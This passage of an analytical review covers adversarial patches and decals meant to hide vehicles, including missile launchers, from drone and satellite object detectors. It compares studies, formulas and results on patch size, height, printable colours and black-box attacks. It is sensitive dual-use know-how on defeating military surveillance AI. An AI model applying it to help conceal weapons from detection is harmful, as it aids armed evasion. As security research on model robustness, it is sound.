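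The failure was real, but it is weak evidence of how well the best printable patch would work. The researchers judged the flights by looking at frames rather than measuring the detection rate at each height. They tried only one method of attack, which was poorly suited to hiding the vehicle that carried the patch, and they mostly left out the step meant to keep patches working as the camera's view changes. They acknowledged most of this. They also suspected that patches would fail across a wide range of real conditions even with vastly greater resources, though they called this a conjecture.

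### What an attacker has to know

In a separate experiment in the report, Zhang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the model. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, divided equally into ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a small classifier that labelled 73% of new pictures correctly, then attacked it five times with different amounts of information.

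An attacker who lacks the model's parameters trains a substitute model, calculates the changes on it and hopes they also work on the original. Architecture in the table means the design of the network, such as the number and size of its layers.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The parameters, and so everything else (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
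| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew nothing brought the classifier's accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing. An attacker who stole the parameters lowered accuracy by only two points more than one who had the data and the architecture. The one-point gap between the two middle cases is too small to show which secret helps an attacker more. When the researchers blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy after the attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

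These numbers probably overstate how well a black-box attack would work against a drone. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that any substitute model trained on them ends up close to the original. A launcher crew is unlikely to have a comparable set of the enemy's drone footage. The attack also changed every pixel of the digital file, which nobody can do with a printed sheet.

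RAND also tested "shelved models", its name for a defence against the theft of a model's parameters. The army splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, uses one and keeps the rest in reserve. If it learns that an enemy has stolen the parameters, it replaces that model with one of the others. The enemy's white-box attack then becomes a black-box attack, because the enemy has never seen the new model.

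The defence can backfire because each model learns from less data and is weaker from the start. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on all the data with three models trained on a third each. Under the same black-box attack, the single model kept 18% accuracy and the three smaller ones only 10% to 12%. A stolen single model keeps 8%, so shelving gains two to four points if a theft happens and loses six to eight if it does not. Taking 11% for the smaller models and $p$ for the chance of theft, the two choices are equal when

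$$18(1-p) + 8p = 11$$

which gives $p = 0.7$. On these figures an army should shelve models only if it thinks theft more likely than not by a wide margin, and only if it would notice the theft in time to make the switch. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend it only where a white-box attack is very likely. An army with a very large collection of images would lose less by dividing it.

### RAND's case against patches

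The argument that patches are impractical rests only partly on the flights. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues put the amount an attacker has to know first among the obstacles. Their own experiment gives this little support, since an attacker with no knowledge did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge. A better argument is that the less an attacker knows, the more data he has to collect and label for his substitute model.

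Size is the second obstacle. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances they consider, so no vehicle could carry it. An American football field is about 49 m wide, almost exactly the width the smaller satellite patch represents on the ground. A patch designed to fill fewer pixels can be smaller. The Dutch patches that hid planes in digital images were a tenth to a fifth as wide as the box around the plane.

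The report contrasts the drone at 400 feet with an aircraft at 25,000 feet that watches from 250 km away. At that distance the aircraft's camera points almost horizontally, so a patch 2 m deep on a flat roof would look about 6 cm deep at most. No roof patch could do much against it, whatever the pattern. The football field is irrelevant to a small drone a few hundred metres from a launcher, which is a much closer match for the desert flights.

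Zhang and colleagues also point out that a drone films continuously, so a patch has to work again and again. Suppose a camera takes $r$ frames a second and the patch hides the vehicle in a share $s$ of them. The average time between detections is

$$t = \frac{1}{r(1-s)}$$

At 30 frames a second, a vehicle hidden by a patch that works in 99% of frames would still reappear about every 3.3 seconds, which the RAND researchers consider often enough for software to track it. The 99% is a generous assumption. At the 74% that Thys and colleagues achieved in digital tests on images of people, the vehicle would reappear about every 0.13 seconds.

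But the formula treats each frame as an independent chance to detect the vehicle. Consecutive frames of video are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, until the drone or the vehicle has moved enough to change the view. If that takes five seconds, a 99% patch hides the vehicle for more than eight minutes on average, and a 74% patch for about 19 seconds. The argument therefore holds only against mediocre patches. A drone operator can improve the odds of detection by circling, or by running the software on each frame at several sizes, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, since a patch that fails when shrunk by a tenth is unlikely to work at every size.

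Hartnett and colleagues' last argument is that ordinary concealment is cheaper, more practical and often more effective. They borrow an example from earlier critics of this kind of research, who pointed out that a sticker might stop software from recognising a stop sign, but so would a bag over the sign. On this view, a patch deserves attention only if it does better than a net or a coat of paint.

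Nobody flew the drone again with a net over the Jeep, and Hartnett and colleagues say they left that comparison for future work. The report compares crude tricks with computed ones only for recorded speech, where some of the crude ones worked better.

The claim is still plausible for a parked launcher. A net works from most angles, deceives the analyst as well as the detector, and can be used without knowing the enemy's software. The claim is weaker for a launcher on the road, because a patch travels with the vehicle. But a civilian trailer body of the kind Iran uses also travels with the launcher, and it may also fool a person.

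Zhang and colleagues add that a patch won't work for long once the enemy discovers it, because it is easy to retrain a model against a known pattern. They concede, however, that a patch that successfully hides something gives nobody a reason to look for the patch.

All of this concerns hiding. The report left deception for later work because time and resources were limited and the sponsor preferred it that way, so its conclusion does not cover patches or decoys that create false launchers. This gap is awkward because the desert patches were most effective at producing false alarms in digital images, and a crew can waste analysts' time without hiding anything.

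### Tests since 2022

Two other teams have since run physical tests. Woo and Lee's printed patches lowered a detector's scores for real cars, so physical patches do not always fail. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on model cars and detected no carryover of the digital effect. They consider all three tests, including their own, too small to measure how much effectiveness a patch loses between the screen and the real world.

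In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues also found that their decal worked much less often from greater heights. Against a model that labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes, it succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 m and 18% from 30 to 40 m. RAND's patches stopped distracting the detector at about the same height. That match is partly luck, because the height at which a patch stops working depends on the camera and the patch's size, but both results suggest that the effect fades as the pattern gets smaller in the image.

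Work on other targets suggests that designers can make patches less sensitive to their size in the image. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, note that few researchers have studied this sensitivity. Their method groups neighbouring pixels into areas of a single colour as it computes the patch, which creates larger shapes that survive when the patch shrinks in the image. The new patches did better than earlier designs in digital and physical tests. But in the physical tests, a camera on the ground viewed the patches on a screen beside life-sized cardboard people. Larger shapes would help a roof patch only if each still covers at least a pixel or so.

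Researchers can now run a more systematic version of the test without going to a desert. *AdvScene* (2026) reconstructs a real scene from photographs and measures how well a fixed patch works as the distance, angle and camera position change. This maps the conditions in which the patch succeeds, which the RAND flights could not do.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites RAND's report to support the view that attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations. It adds that hacking the system around the model is often more practical for someone with access to it. Zhang and colleagues had similarly argued that an intruder in the enemy's network can do more damage in other ways than by altering pixels.

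DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same lack of evidence. It says on its page for *SABER*, a programme to test military AI by attacking it, that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks remain "largely unknown". That is also the better reading of the desert flights, because one team's failure with one type of patch cannot show that the risk is low.

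The programme plans to cover much of what RAND left out. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), teams of attackers will target a drone and a ground vehicle that carry several kinds of sensor, in field tests lasting at least seven days each. The teams may use printed patches, hacking or electronic warfare, and DARPA will vary how much they know about the target. DARPA will also measure how much computing power they use, which is relevant to RAND's argument about cost.

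In May 2026, the American software company Kitware announced a two-year contract to develop software for the programme and join its field tests (Kitware, 2026), so the work should continue into 2028. Participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, and the public may never see the results.

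## Printed patches on and beside cars

RAND's printed sheets failed in the desert, but sheets of about the same size had more effect on a detector used on footage of a street. Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, fixed computer-generated patches to car roofs, laid others on the ground around the cars and filmed the cars from above. The detector's scores for the cars fell by between 25% and 80%. Their study is the main evidence that a printed patch can work against an overhead camera.

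Woo and Lee's 2026 paper appears to reuse the physical results of Du and colleagues rather than independently confirm them, though its text reads as if Woo and Lee had filmed the cars themselves. The caption of its table of physical results credits Du and colleagues, and all 11 scores in it are the same as theirs. Woo and Lee's frame counts, 5,225 for a side street and 2,126 for a car park, also match the totals from Du and colleagues, who recorded 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without in the street, and 1,084 with and 1,042 without in the car park.

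Du and colleagues ran the only physical experiment, which produced just under five minutes of video at 25 frames a second. Woo and Lee contributed new digital tests.

### The cars, the cameras and the patches

Du and colleagues filmed the street from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and the car park from a drone at 60 m. They used the YOLOv3 detector, trained first on everyday photographs and then on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars. Its average precision was only 50% on new pictures from the same collection, so it made many mistakes even without a patch.

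The roof patch was an A0 sheet (1,189 by 841 mm). On a car 4.5 m by 1.8 m, it covers about an eighth of the area visible from above, roughly the same share as a 2 m square on a 12 m launcher. The other design was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground along three sides of the car. The strips left the car uncovered but used almost twice as much paper as the roof patch. Woo and Lee added a two-strip version, with one strip on each side of the car, and tested it only digitally.

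Both teams computed the patches with the penalty that Thys and colleagues used, while varying the patch's size, angle and brightness. Besides full knowledge of the detector, Du and colleagues had the advantage of computing the street patches on 780 photographs of that street from the same height, and the car park patches on 500 drone photographs of that car park. To have the same advantage, a launcher crew would have to know where the enemy's drone was going to find it and what the drone's view of that place would look like.

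### Why a lower score is not always a missed car

Du and colleagues measured how far the patch lowered the objectness score. In a digital test, the same picture exists with and without the patch, so they could compare the two scores for each car. The average fall in objectness is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\tilde{s}_i}{s_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cars, $s_i$ is the score of car $i$ without the patch, and $\tilde{s}_i$ is its score with the patch. If a car's score drops from 0.9 to 0.3, it has fallen by 67%.

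On a real street, nobody can film the same moment twice. For the printed patches, they therefore divided one average by another:

$$Q = \frac{\text{mean score over frames with the patch}}{\text{mean score over frames without it}}$$

A ratio of 0.25 means the car's average score fell to a quarter of its usual level. A strong patch has a high $R$ and a low $Q$.

Neither number is the share of cars that the detector missed. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and a patch lowers every score by 40%. The detector still reports a car whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.57, but it misses one whose score falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

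Averages over video can hide even more. A ratio of 0.34 could mean that the car scored about a third of its usual level in every frame, which would keep it below the threshold. It could also mean that the car scored normally in a third of the frames and close to zero in the rest. At 25 frames a second, the detector would then find the car about eight times a second, often enough for software to track it easily.

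Du and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised detection rate. This is the share of frames in which the patched car scores above a chosen threshold, divided by the same share for the unpatched car. This rate is much closer to what a drone operator needs to know. Like the scores, it varied from car to car, and it also depended on the threshold.

### On the roof or around the car, in digital images

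The table shows the digital results for the street. The random patches are size-matched controls.

| Patch | Fall in objectness, Du and colleagues | Fall in objectness, Woo and Lee | Average precision, Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.2% |
| Roof, random | 29.0% | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof, computed | 71.2% | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Three strips, random | 22.0% | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Three strips, computed | 81.4% | 85.5% | 7.5% |
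| Two strips, random | – | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Two strips, computed | – | 67.4% | 10.9% |

The two teams' scores agree closely, which is good evidence that the digital effect is real, at least for this type of detector.

Both papers conclude that strips around the car work better than a roof patch in digital images. That is true when measured by objectness, but the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more (to 6.0%, against 7.5% for the strips) and used about half as much printed material.

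Nearly three quarters of the drop in average precision came from putting any busy rectangle on the roof. A random roof patch, used as a control, took the detector from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the computed pattern took off only another 14 points. Woo and Lee write that the computed patterns caused most of the drop in performance, rather than the mere presence of a patch. That is true of objectness, where the random patch accounts for 29 of the 73 points, but not of average precision.

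Random strips also lowered the detector's average precision by 29 points, though they covered no part of the car. Woo and Lee note that average precision can also drop because the detector draws its boxes in slightly different places or merges them differently. A strange object next to a car may have made the box less accurate without hiding the car. The two-strip version gives the best evidence that the pattern itself has an effect. Random strips lowered average precision by 17 points, and the computed ones lowered it by another 29.

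Woo and Lee also varied the weight on total variation, the smoothness penalty. The three strips lowered objectness by 33% with no penalty and by 81% with a weight of 1. With a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour but still lowered objectness by 47%.

Woo and Lee say the patch did poorly without smoothing because such a patch is too irregular to work in the physical world. But this was a digital test, so the cause is more likely the patch's small size in the image. They shrank each picture to 256 pixels square before giving it to the detector. If a picture shows 50 m of street, each pixel covers about 20 cm, and a strip is one pixel wide. Fine detail would disappear at that scale even without printing.

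### On the roof or around the car, in print

Du and colleagues used three cars of their own for the physical test. Each figure is the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

| Place | Car and conditions | Roof patch | Three strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street | Grey, parked in shade | 0.255 | – |
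| Street | Grey, moving | 0.343 | – |
| Street | White, parked in sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Street | White, parked in shade | 0.197 | – |
| Street | White, moving | 0.286 | – |
| Car park | Grey, parked in sun | 0.509 | – |
| Car park | White, parked in sun | 0.746 | – |
| Car park | Blue, parked in shade | 0.208 | – |

In both direct comparisons, the roof patch worked better than the strips, which did little on the white car. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors, a change of viewpoint or a partly hidden strip can spoil the effect. A roof patch stays lined up with the car. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence that roof patches work better comes from only two comparisons, both of parked cars in the sun.

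Driving barely weakened the roof patch on the white car but weakened it somewhat on the grey one. This matters for launchers because strips on the ground don't help a moving vehicle. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) treats roof patches as suitable for moving cars and surrounding patches as suitable for parked ones. A launcher crew would also have to collect the strips before leaving, or they would show where the launcher had been.

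Du and colleagues put only computed patches on the cars, with no random printed patch as a control, so nobody knows how much a random poster on the roof would have done. Their digital controls give a rough idea, since a random roof patch lowered objectness by 29% in the street and by 51% in the car park.

By that standard, the street results are impressive but the car park results are not. On the street, printed roof patches lowered the scores by 66% to 80%. In the car park, the grey car's score fell by 49% and the white car's by 25%, no more than a random patch achieved digitally. Only the blue car's score fell much further, by 79%, and the detector had given that car a lower score to begin with. The strips around the white car lowered its score by 25%, about the same as random strips did in a digital image. These comparisons are rough because $R$ and $Q$ are calculated differently. Even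 so, most of the evidence for printed patches comes from the roofs of two cars, filmed from one building.

Du and colleagues filmed at a third to a half of RAND's usual height and designed their patches to hide the cars that carried them, so their street results do not contradict the null result Hartnett and colleagues reported from the desert.

### Training a patch for bad weather

Rain, fog and changing light alter the colours that reach the camera. Du and colleagues simulated these conditions, along with snow and autumn leaves, while computing patches, but this made the patches less effective. On car roofs in the street, they lowered objectness by 60%, against 71% for patches computed without weather. They also did worse when the researchers added weather to the test images.

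Woo and Lee found the same in all six of their comparisons and concluded that simulated weather does not help and may do harm. They suggest that fog or rain partly hides the patch while it is being computed, so the algorithm gets inconsistent signals about which colours work. Their simulated weather was harsh. It could darken a picture until it was almost black, and it lowered average precision from 56.2% to 34.2% on pictures with no patch.

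But their own table shows the opposite for average precision, which the patches computed with weather lowered more in all six comparisons. On roofs in clear conditions, for example, they lowered it to 4.1%, against 6.0% for the patches computed without weather. Woo and Lee do not explain this. Whether weather simulation is useless therefore depends on whether one cares about the score or the final detections, and an operator cares about the detections.

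*URAdv* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at China's Air Force Engineering University, reports better results. The team computed patches on drone images with simulated rain, snow, fog, frost, camera blur and sensor noise. The attack success rate averaged 82.0% against the model the patches were designed for and 78.5% against other models. The method also simulates glare and shadows and combines patches of different sizes, so the weather's contribution to these averages is unclear. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) describes a later framework that includes blur from a fast-moving drone in the computation, and reports a 19.2% higher success rate on blurred images.

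None of this settles what happens in a real storm. Du and colleagues filmed their printed patches only in sun and shade.

### Patches as background

The idea of hiding an object without touching it is older than the strips. Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), whose method RAND used, describes a patch that made YOLOv3 miss nearly every object in a picture, even those far from the patch. In overhead images, patches beside the target were weaker, as in the Dutch tests with planes.

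Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, blamed the gap between patch and target. They noticed that patches worked better when they were larger and closer to the object, and that detectors relied a good deal on the ground around a plane. So they placed the plane on top of the patch. They photographed a model aircraft, cut out its outline, and used an algorithm to change only the pixels outside it. The finished pattern reaches the edge of the plane on every side without covering any of it.

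They tested this on 20 detectors and with scale models. They reported a strong effect, even on detectors they had not designed it for. Scale models reproduce the geometry of an overhead view, but with much less air between the camera and the target.

Two studies from 2025 develop the idea. In *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection*, Liu, Xu and colleagues divided the background pattern into two parts and computed each to fool a different detector. They report that in tests with scale models, this helped the pattern fool other detectors too. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* adapts the background pattern to complex surroundings and reports good results in both digital and printed tests.

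A square mat under a launcher 12 m long would cover at least 144 m², four times the area of the vehicle. A crew with time to spread that much material could spread a camouflage net over the launcher instead. A mat makes more sense for aircraft, which return to the same parking places and are awkward to cover.

### Newer detectors, and attackers who know less

Du and colleagues attacked a detector from 2018 that they had trained themselves. Their results show that someone who has such a model can compute a pattern that weakens it. The results do not establish whether a launcher crew could do the same to a current system it has never seen, though newer detectors may have similar weaknesses. Finding out requires testing attacks on newer detectors that the attacker knows less about.

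Researchers have been slow to test patches on newer detectors. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) still tests overhead patches on YOLOv3 and two versions of YOLOv5. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* uses YOLOv8, which no longer has a separate objectness score to lower. The study's patches interfere with box positions and classification instead, so removing the objectness score has not prevented this kind of attack.

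*Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025) replaces the roof patch with a pattern that covers the whole vehicle and is computed for a range of distances. It also reports 84.5% success over time, a more informative measure for drone video than an average score. The study included physical tests and reported that the pattern also affected detectors it was not designed for.

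*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on attackers with less knowledge, who cannot see inside the detector but can give it pictures and read the results. The attack places four small squares, each a single colour, on every plane in an overhead picture. The algorithm starts with a set of random arrangements, combines and alters them, and runs the detector on the new versions. It keeps those that lower the detector's confidence and repeats the process up to 100 times. One version first slides coloured squares over the plane to find where they lower the score most, then searches mainly in those places.

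They used 100 pictures with 407 planes. The table gives the share of planes that the detector missed.

| Squares on the plane | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Computed, search over the whole plane | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| Computed, search in sensitive places | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |
| Best white-box method in the comparison | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |

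YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u are updated versions of older detectors. The attack without inside knowledge did about as well as the best white-box method, so keeping a model's parameters secret is not enough to protect it. The controls are also much cleaner than Woo and Lee's. Random squares hid hardly any additional planes, which means nearly all the effect came from choosing the colours and positions.

Guo and colleagues then stuck squares of coloured paper on four metal model aircraft, and YOLOv5u missed all four. But the camera did not move, and they did not try randomly chosen squares for comparison.

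*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) used similar access, but not on overhead images. Its patches strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which use convolutional filters, and substantially suppressed detections by YOLOS, which uses a newer network design called a transformer. In a small trial, printed patches also worked from several viewpoints.

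Both methods need a detector that returns results for test images. Guo and colleagues' algorithm queries it repeatedly with one picture and chooses the squares to suit that picture. A launcher crew cannot submit test images to an enemy drone and does not have the picture the drone is about to take.

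## Roof decals in colours a printer can reproduce

Most of the patches described so far were designed digitally and then printed, with at most a penalty for unprintable colours. In a September 2026 study, Shrestha and colleagues built the physical limits into the computation. Their algorithm was limited to colours they had measured on one particular printer, a square small enough for a vehicle's roof, and detail coarse enough for an overhead camera to record. In simulation, the decal hid vehicles from some models but had almost no effect on detectors.

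### Measuring the printer

Thys and colleagues used a non-printability score, which the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) traces to Sharif and colleagues. The score penalises unprintable colours but does not forbid them, and its reliability depends on the list of printable colours it uses.

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the colours they had sent to the printer. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where people can barely see a difference of 1. The printed colours were 46% less vivid on average.

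They then computed two patches that shared all 17 recorded settings except the palette. One could use an evenly spaced set of screen colours, and the other could use only colours from the scanned chart.

### Why height erases fine patterns

As with the 2 m patch on a launcher, the number of printed elements that fall across one image pixel is

$$\rho = \frac{N g}{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of elements across the patch, $g$ is the ground sample distance and $s$ is the patch's width. Both patches had 256 elements across 2 m, and the researchers designed them for 5.6 cm per pixel. That gives 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2.

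Each image pixel therefore averages about 51 elements, and the whole patch is about 36 pixels wide in the image. Shrestha and colleagues limited fine detail during the computation so that the algorithm would not rely on detail the camera would lose.

The ratio is proportional to height. With the study's virtual camera, it is about 3.6 at 20 m, 7.2 at 40 m and 10.8 at 60 m. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, an earlier study using drone photographs taken from 25 to 120 m, accounted for height by rescaling the pasted patch to suit each picture. This gives the algorithm a patch of the right size, but it can't restore detail that the camera loses.

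### Simulated traffic and thirteen tests

The images came from a simulated city built with video game software. They show ten civilian vehicles, from hatchbacks to a box truck, seen from heights of about 20 to 60 m and at angles from straight above to 70 degrees off vertical. A simulator gives the camera's exact position for every picture, which is hard to get from a real drone. But the weather was always clear and the camera was still for each shot, so nothing was blurred.

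The researchers computed the patches on 855 views of vehicles from almost directly overhead. They tested the patches on 2,534 views of three vehicles they had held back: two pickups and the box truck, which is the most like a launcher of the ten vehicles.

The researchers tested the patches on six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, four detectors, and CLIPSeg, which marks whatever matches a written prompt. They tried three prompts with CLIPSeg, making thirteen test conditions across the eleven models. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a patch, so that condition produced no result. The algorithm had access to only one segmentation model (SegFormer-B0) and one detector (RetinaNet) while computing the patches, so the other tests measured whether the patches transferred to models it had not used.

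The results are attack success rates, so they count only the views in which the model found the vehicle without a patch.

### What the control was

The abstract refers to a "size-matched optimized control" for every rate, but the methods section describes an unoptimised one. The results tables match the methods section, so "optimized" is probably a mistake.

The printable patch is a recoloured version of an existing cargo marking. Recolouring leaves the algorithm 1,386 values to adjust, compared with 196,608 for a free pattern of the same size. The control is the original marking, pasted onto the same vehicles at the same size.

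The cargo marking is a reasonable control for the value of computing the pattern, but a poor one for the effect of covering the roof. SegFormer-B0 missed 0.1% of vehicles with the cargo marking and 12.7% of those with the computed patch. In a separate comparison, a plain grey square of the same size hid 8.2%, so the computed pattern added only 4.5 percentage points.

The cargo marking seems to help the model recognise a vehicle. This was clearest on the box truck, the vehicle most like a launcher. SegFormer-B0 often missed much of the truck's blank roof, and anything placed there filled in the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the model's outline and the truck rose from its bare-roof level by an average of 0.085 with a grey square, 0.128 with the computed patch and 0.153 with the cargo marking. The patch therefore helped the model outline the truck, and helped more than a grey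 square did.

The paper gives the decal's coverage of the roof as about 18% in one passage and 78% in another, so the true figure is unclear.

### Which models the decal fooled

The table shows the share of vehicles each model missed with the printable patch and with the cargo marking. All figures come from one run of the algorithm.

| Model | Computed patch | Cargo marking | Difference, in points |
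|---|---|---|---|
| **Segmentation** | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| **Written prompt** | | | |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 42.1% | 37.0% | 5.1 |
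| **Detectors** | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |

The largest figure, for DeepLabv3-R101, is the least useful because the model found only 27% of the vehicles even when they carried no patch. With CLIPSeg, the cargo marking alone caused most of the drop in detection.

The patch hardly affected the detectors, even RetinaNet, which was used to compute it. The patch in screen colours did slightly better, but it raised no detector's miss rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over the control. Depending on the detector, between about a third and nine tenths of the misses also occurred with the cargo marking.

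However, patches on roofs can affect detectors. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) pasted patches onto real drone photographs of vehicles in *EVD4UAV* and tested them on three detectors they had trained on photographs from the same collection. The table gives average precision for one of these detectors, YOLOv8.

| Patch on the roof | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
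| Random noise | 95.3% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Computed against YOLOv8 | 33.7% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| The same patch, made smaller | 34.7% | 39.9% | 98.6% |
| Computed without any detector | 94.0% | 83.0% | 97.2% |

Here the computed pattern caused nearly all of the effect. But Sun and colleagues used digital patches with no limit on colour and had full access to the detector. The last row shows the better of two patches they made without a detector. That patch is closer to what a launcher crew could attempt, and it had little effect at 50 or 90 m.

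The constraints on Shrestha and colleagues' decal may explain much of the contrast. In a test with a 1.2 m patch, imposing all of them cut the success rate on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%. The team did not run that comparison on a detector.

### Which colours matter

Limiting a patch to printable colours sometimes made it more effective. Shrestha and colleagues computed one patch in printable colours and one in screen colours, three times each. The printable patch did better on three of the six segmentation models, by 12 points on DeepLabv3-R101, 4 on SegFormer-B0 and half a point on SegFormer-B2. The other three showed no clear difference. The screen-colour patch did better on CLIPSeg, by 12 points, and on two detectors, by one or two.

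That patch might lose those advantages when printed, because its median colour was 8.0 away from the nearest colour the printer could produce. The researchers printed only the other patch.

The researchers suspected that duller colours helped by making the algorithm rely on broad shapes, and computed eleven more patches to test this. The choice of hues affected the success rate, but making the colours more vivid or changing the number of inks, from 3 to 32, did not. Three palettes that matched the printable one in number of colours, lightness and vividness, but had different hues, succeeded 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time, against 15.1% for the printable palette in the same experiment. Repeated runs with one palette usually differed by about 2 percentage points.

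The researchers have no explanation for this, and they tried it on only one model. But *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports similar results. In its digital tests on people, patterns computed for one camouflage palette and repainted in another worked no better than random patterns. Changing the brightness of one colour could raise the detector's average precision by 17 points. Fading or dust would change all of a decal's colours at once, which neither study tested.

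### Looking from higher up or from the side

The next table shows how often the printable patch hid a vehicle from SegFormer-B0. The rows for height include only views from nearly straight above, to separate the effect of height from that of viewing angle.

| View | Views tested | Hidden by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees off vertical | 357 | 28.9% |
| 20 to 30 degrees | 192 | 17.2% |
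| 40 to 50 degrees | 328 | 4.0% |
| 60 to 70 degrees | 80 | 0.0% |
| From 19 to 30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| From 30 to 40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| From 40 to 50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| From 50 to 63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

Success rates varied much less with time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%. The detectors' results showed no clear pattern with angle, which is unsurprising because the patch barely affected them from any direction.

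The formula predicts that the patch gets weaker with height, but not this fast. Between 25 and 35 m, the number of elements per pixel rises by 40%, while the success rate falls by nearly three quarters. The researchers did not test the grey square at each height, so some of the 69% may come from covering the roof.

These heights also apply only to the study's wide-angle camera, which records about 7 to 9 cm per pixel at 50 to 63 m. A camera with a 100 mm lens and pixels 0.005 mm wide would record the same detail from about 1,400 to 1,800 m. An operator with a long lens could fly much higher and still view the patch at the level of detail where it works best. Looking from the side is a more reliable precaution because a longer lens doesn't undo the foreshortening of a flat roof.

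All the rates come from three vehicles, so hundreds of views add less evidence than they seem to. Shrestha and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing three vehicles at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate many times. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times, so the method can confirm an effect only if the patch works on all three vehicles. Failing to confirm an effect is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

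### One pattern for every vehicle

A printed decal has to work in any picture the drone takes. To measure how much this requirement weakens the patch, Shrestha and colleagues chose 24 views of the two pickups from straight above, evenly spaced through the collection and regardless of whether the attack had worked on them. For each view they computed a separate patch with the same size, position and objective as the shared one.

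| Patch | Vehicles hidden | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| Shared, any colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One per view, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| One per view, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |

The last column shows how much of the vehicle outside the patch the model stopped labelling as a vehicle. A patch made for one picture could make the model miss a large part of the pickup that the patch did not cover. The shared patches mostly affected the area they covered.

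More training pictures would probably not help, because a shared patch removed only 3.3% of the pixels outside its edges even on its training pictures, and 2.2% on new ones. It did poorly because one pattern had to work for many vehicles, heights and positions at once.

The results for patches made for one view are an upper limit, and these patches could not be used as an attack, because the researchers tested each one on the exact picture they had computed it for, with no change in angle, light or ink. Brown and colleagues had noted in 2017 that a sticker that works in any scene has to be much larger than one made for a single image, where changing one pixel can be enough if the picture is tiny. The coloured squares of Guo and colleagues may have done so well partly because their algorithm chose them separately for each picture.

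A launcher crew needs a pattern for only one type of vehicle, which is easier than a pattern for all traffic, but the pattern must still work from every direction a drone might come. Shrestha and colleagues did not test a patch made for one vehicle and many views.

### Twenty-one photographs without a success

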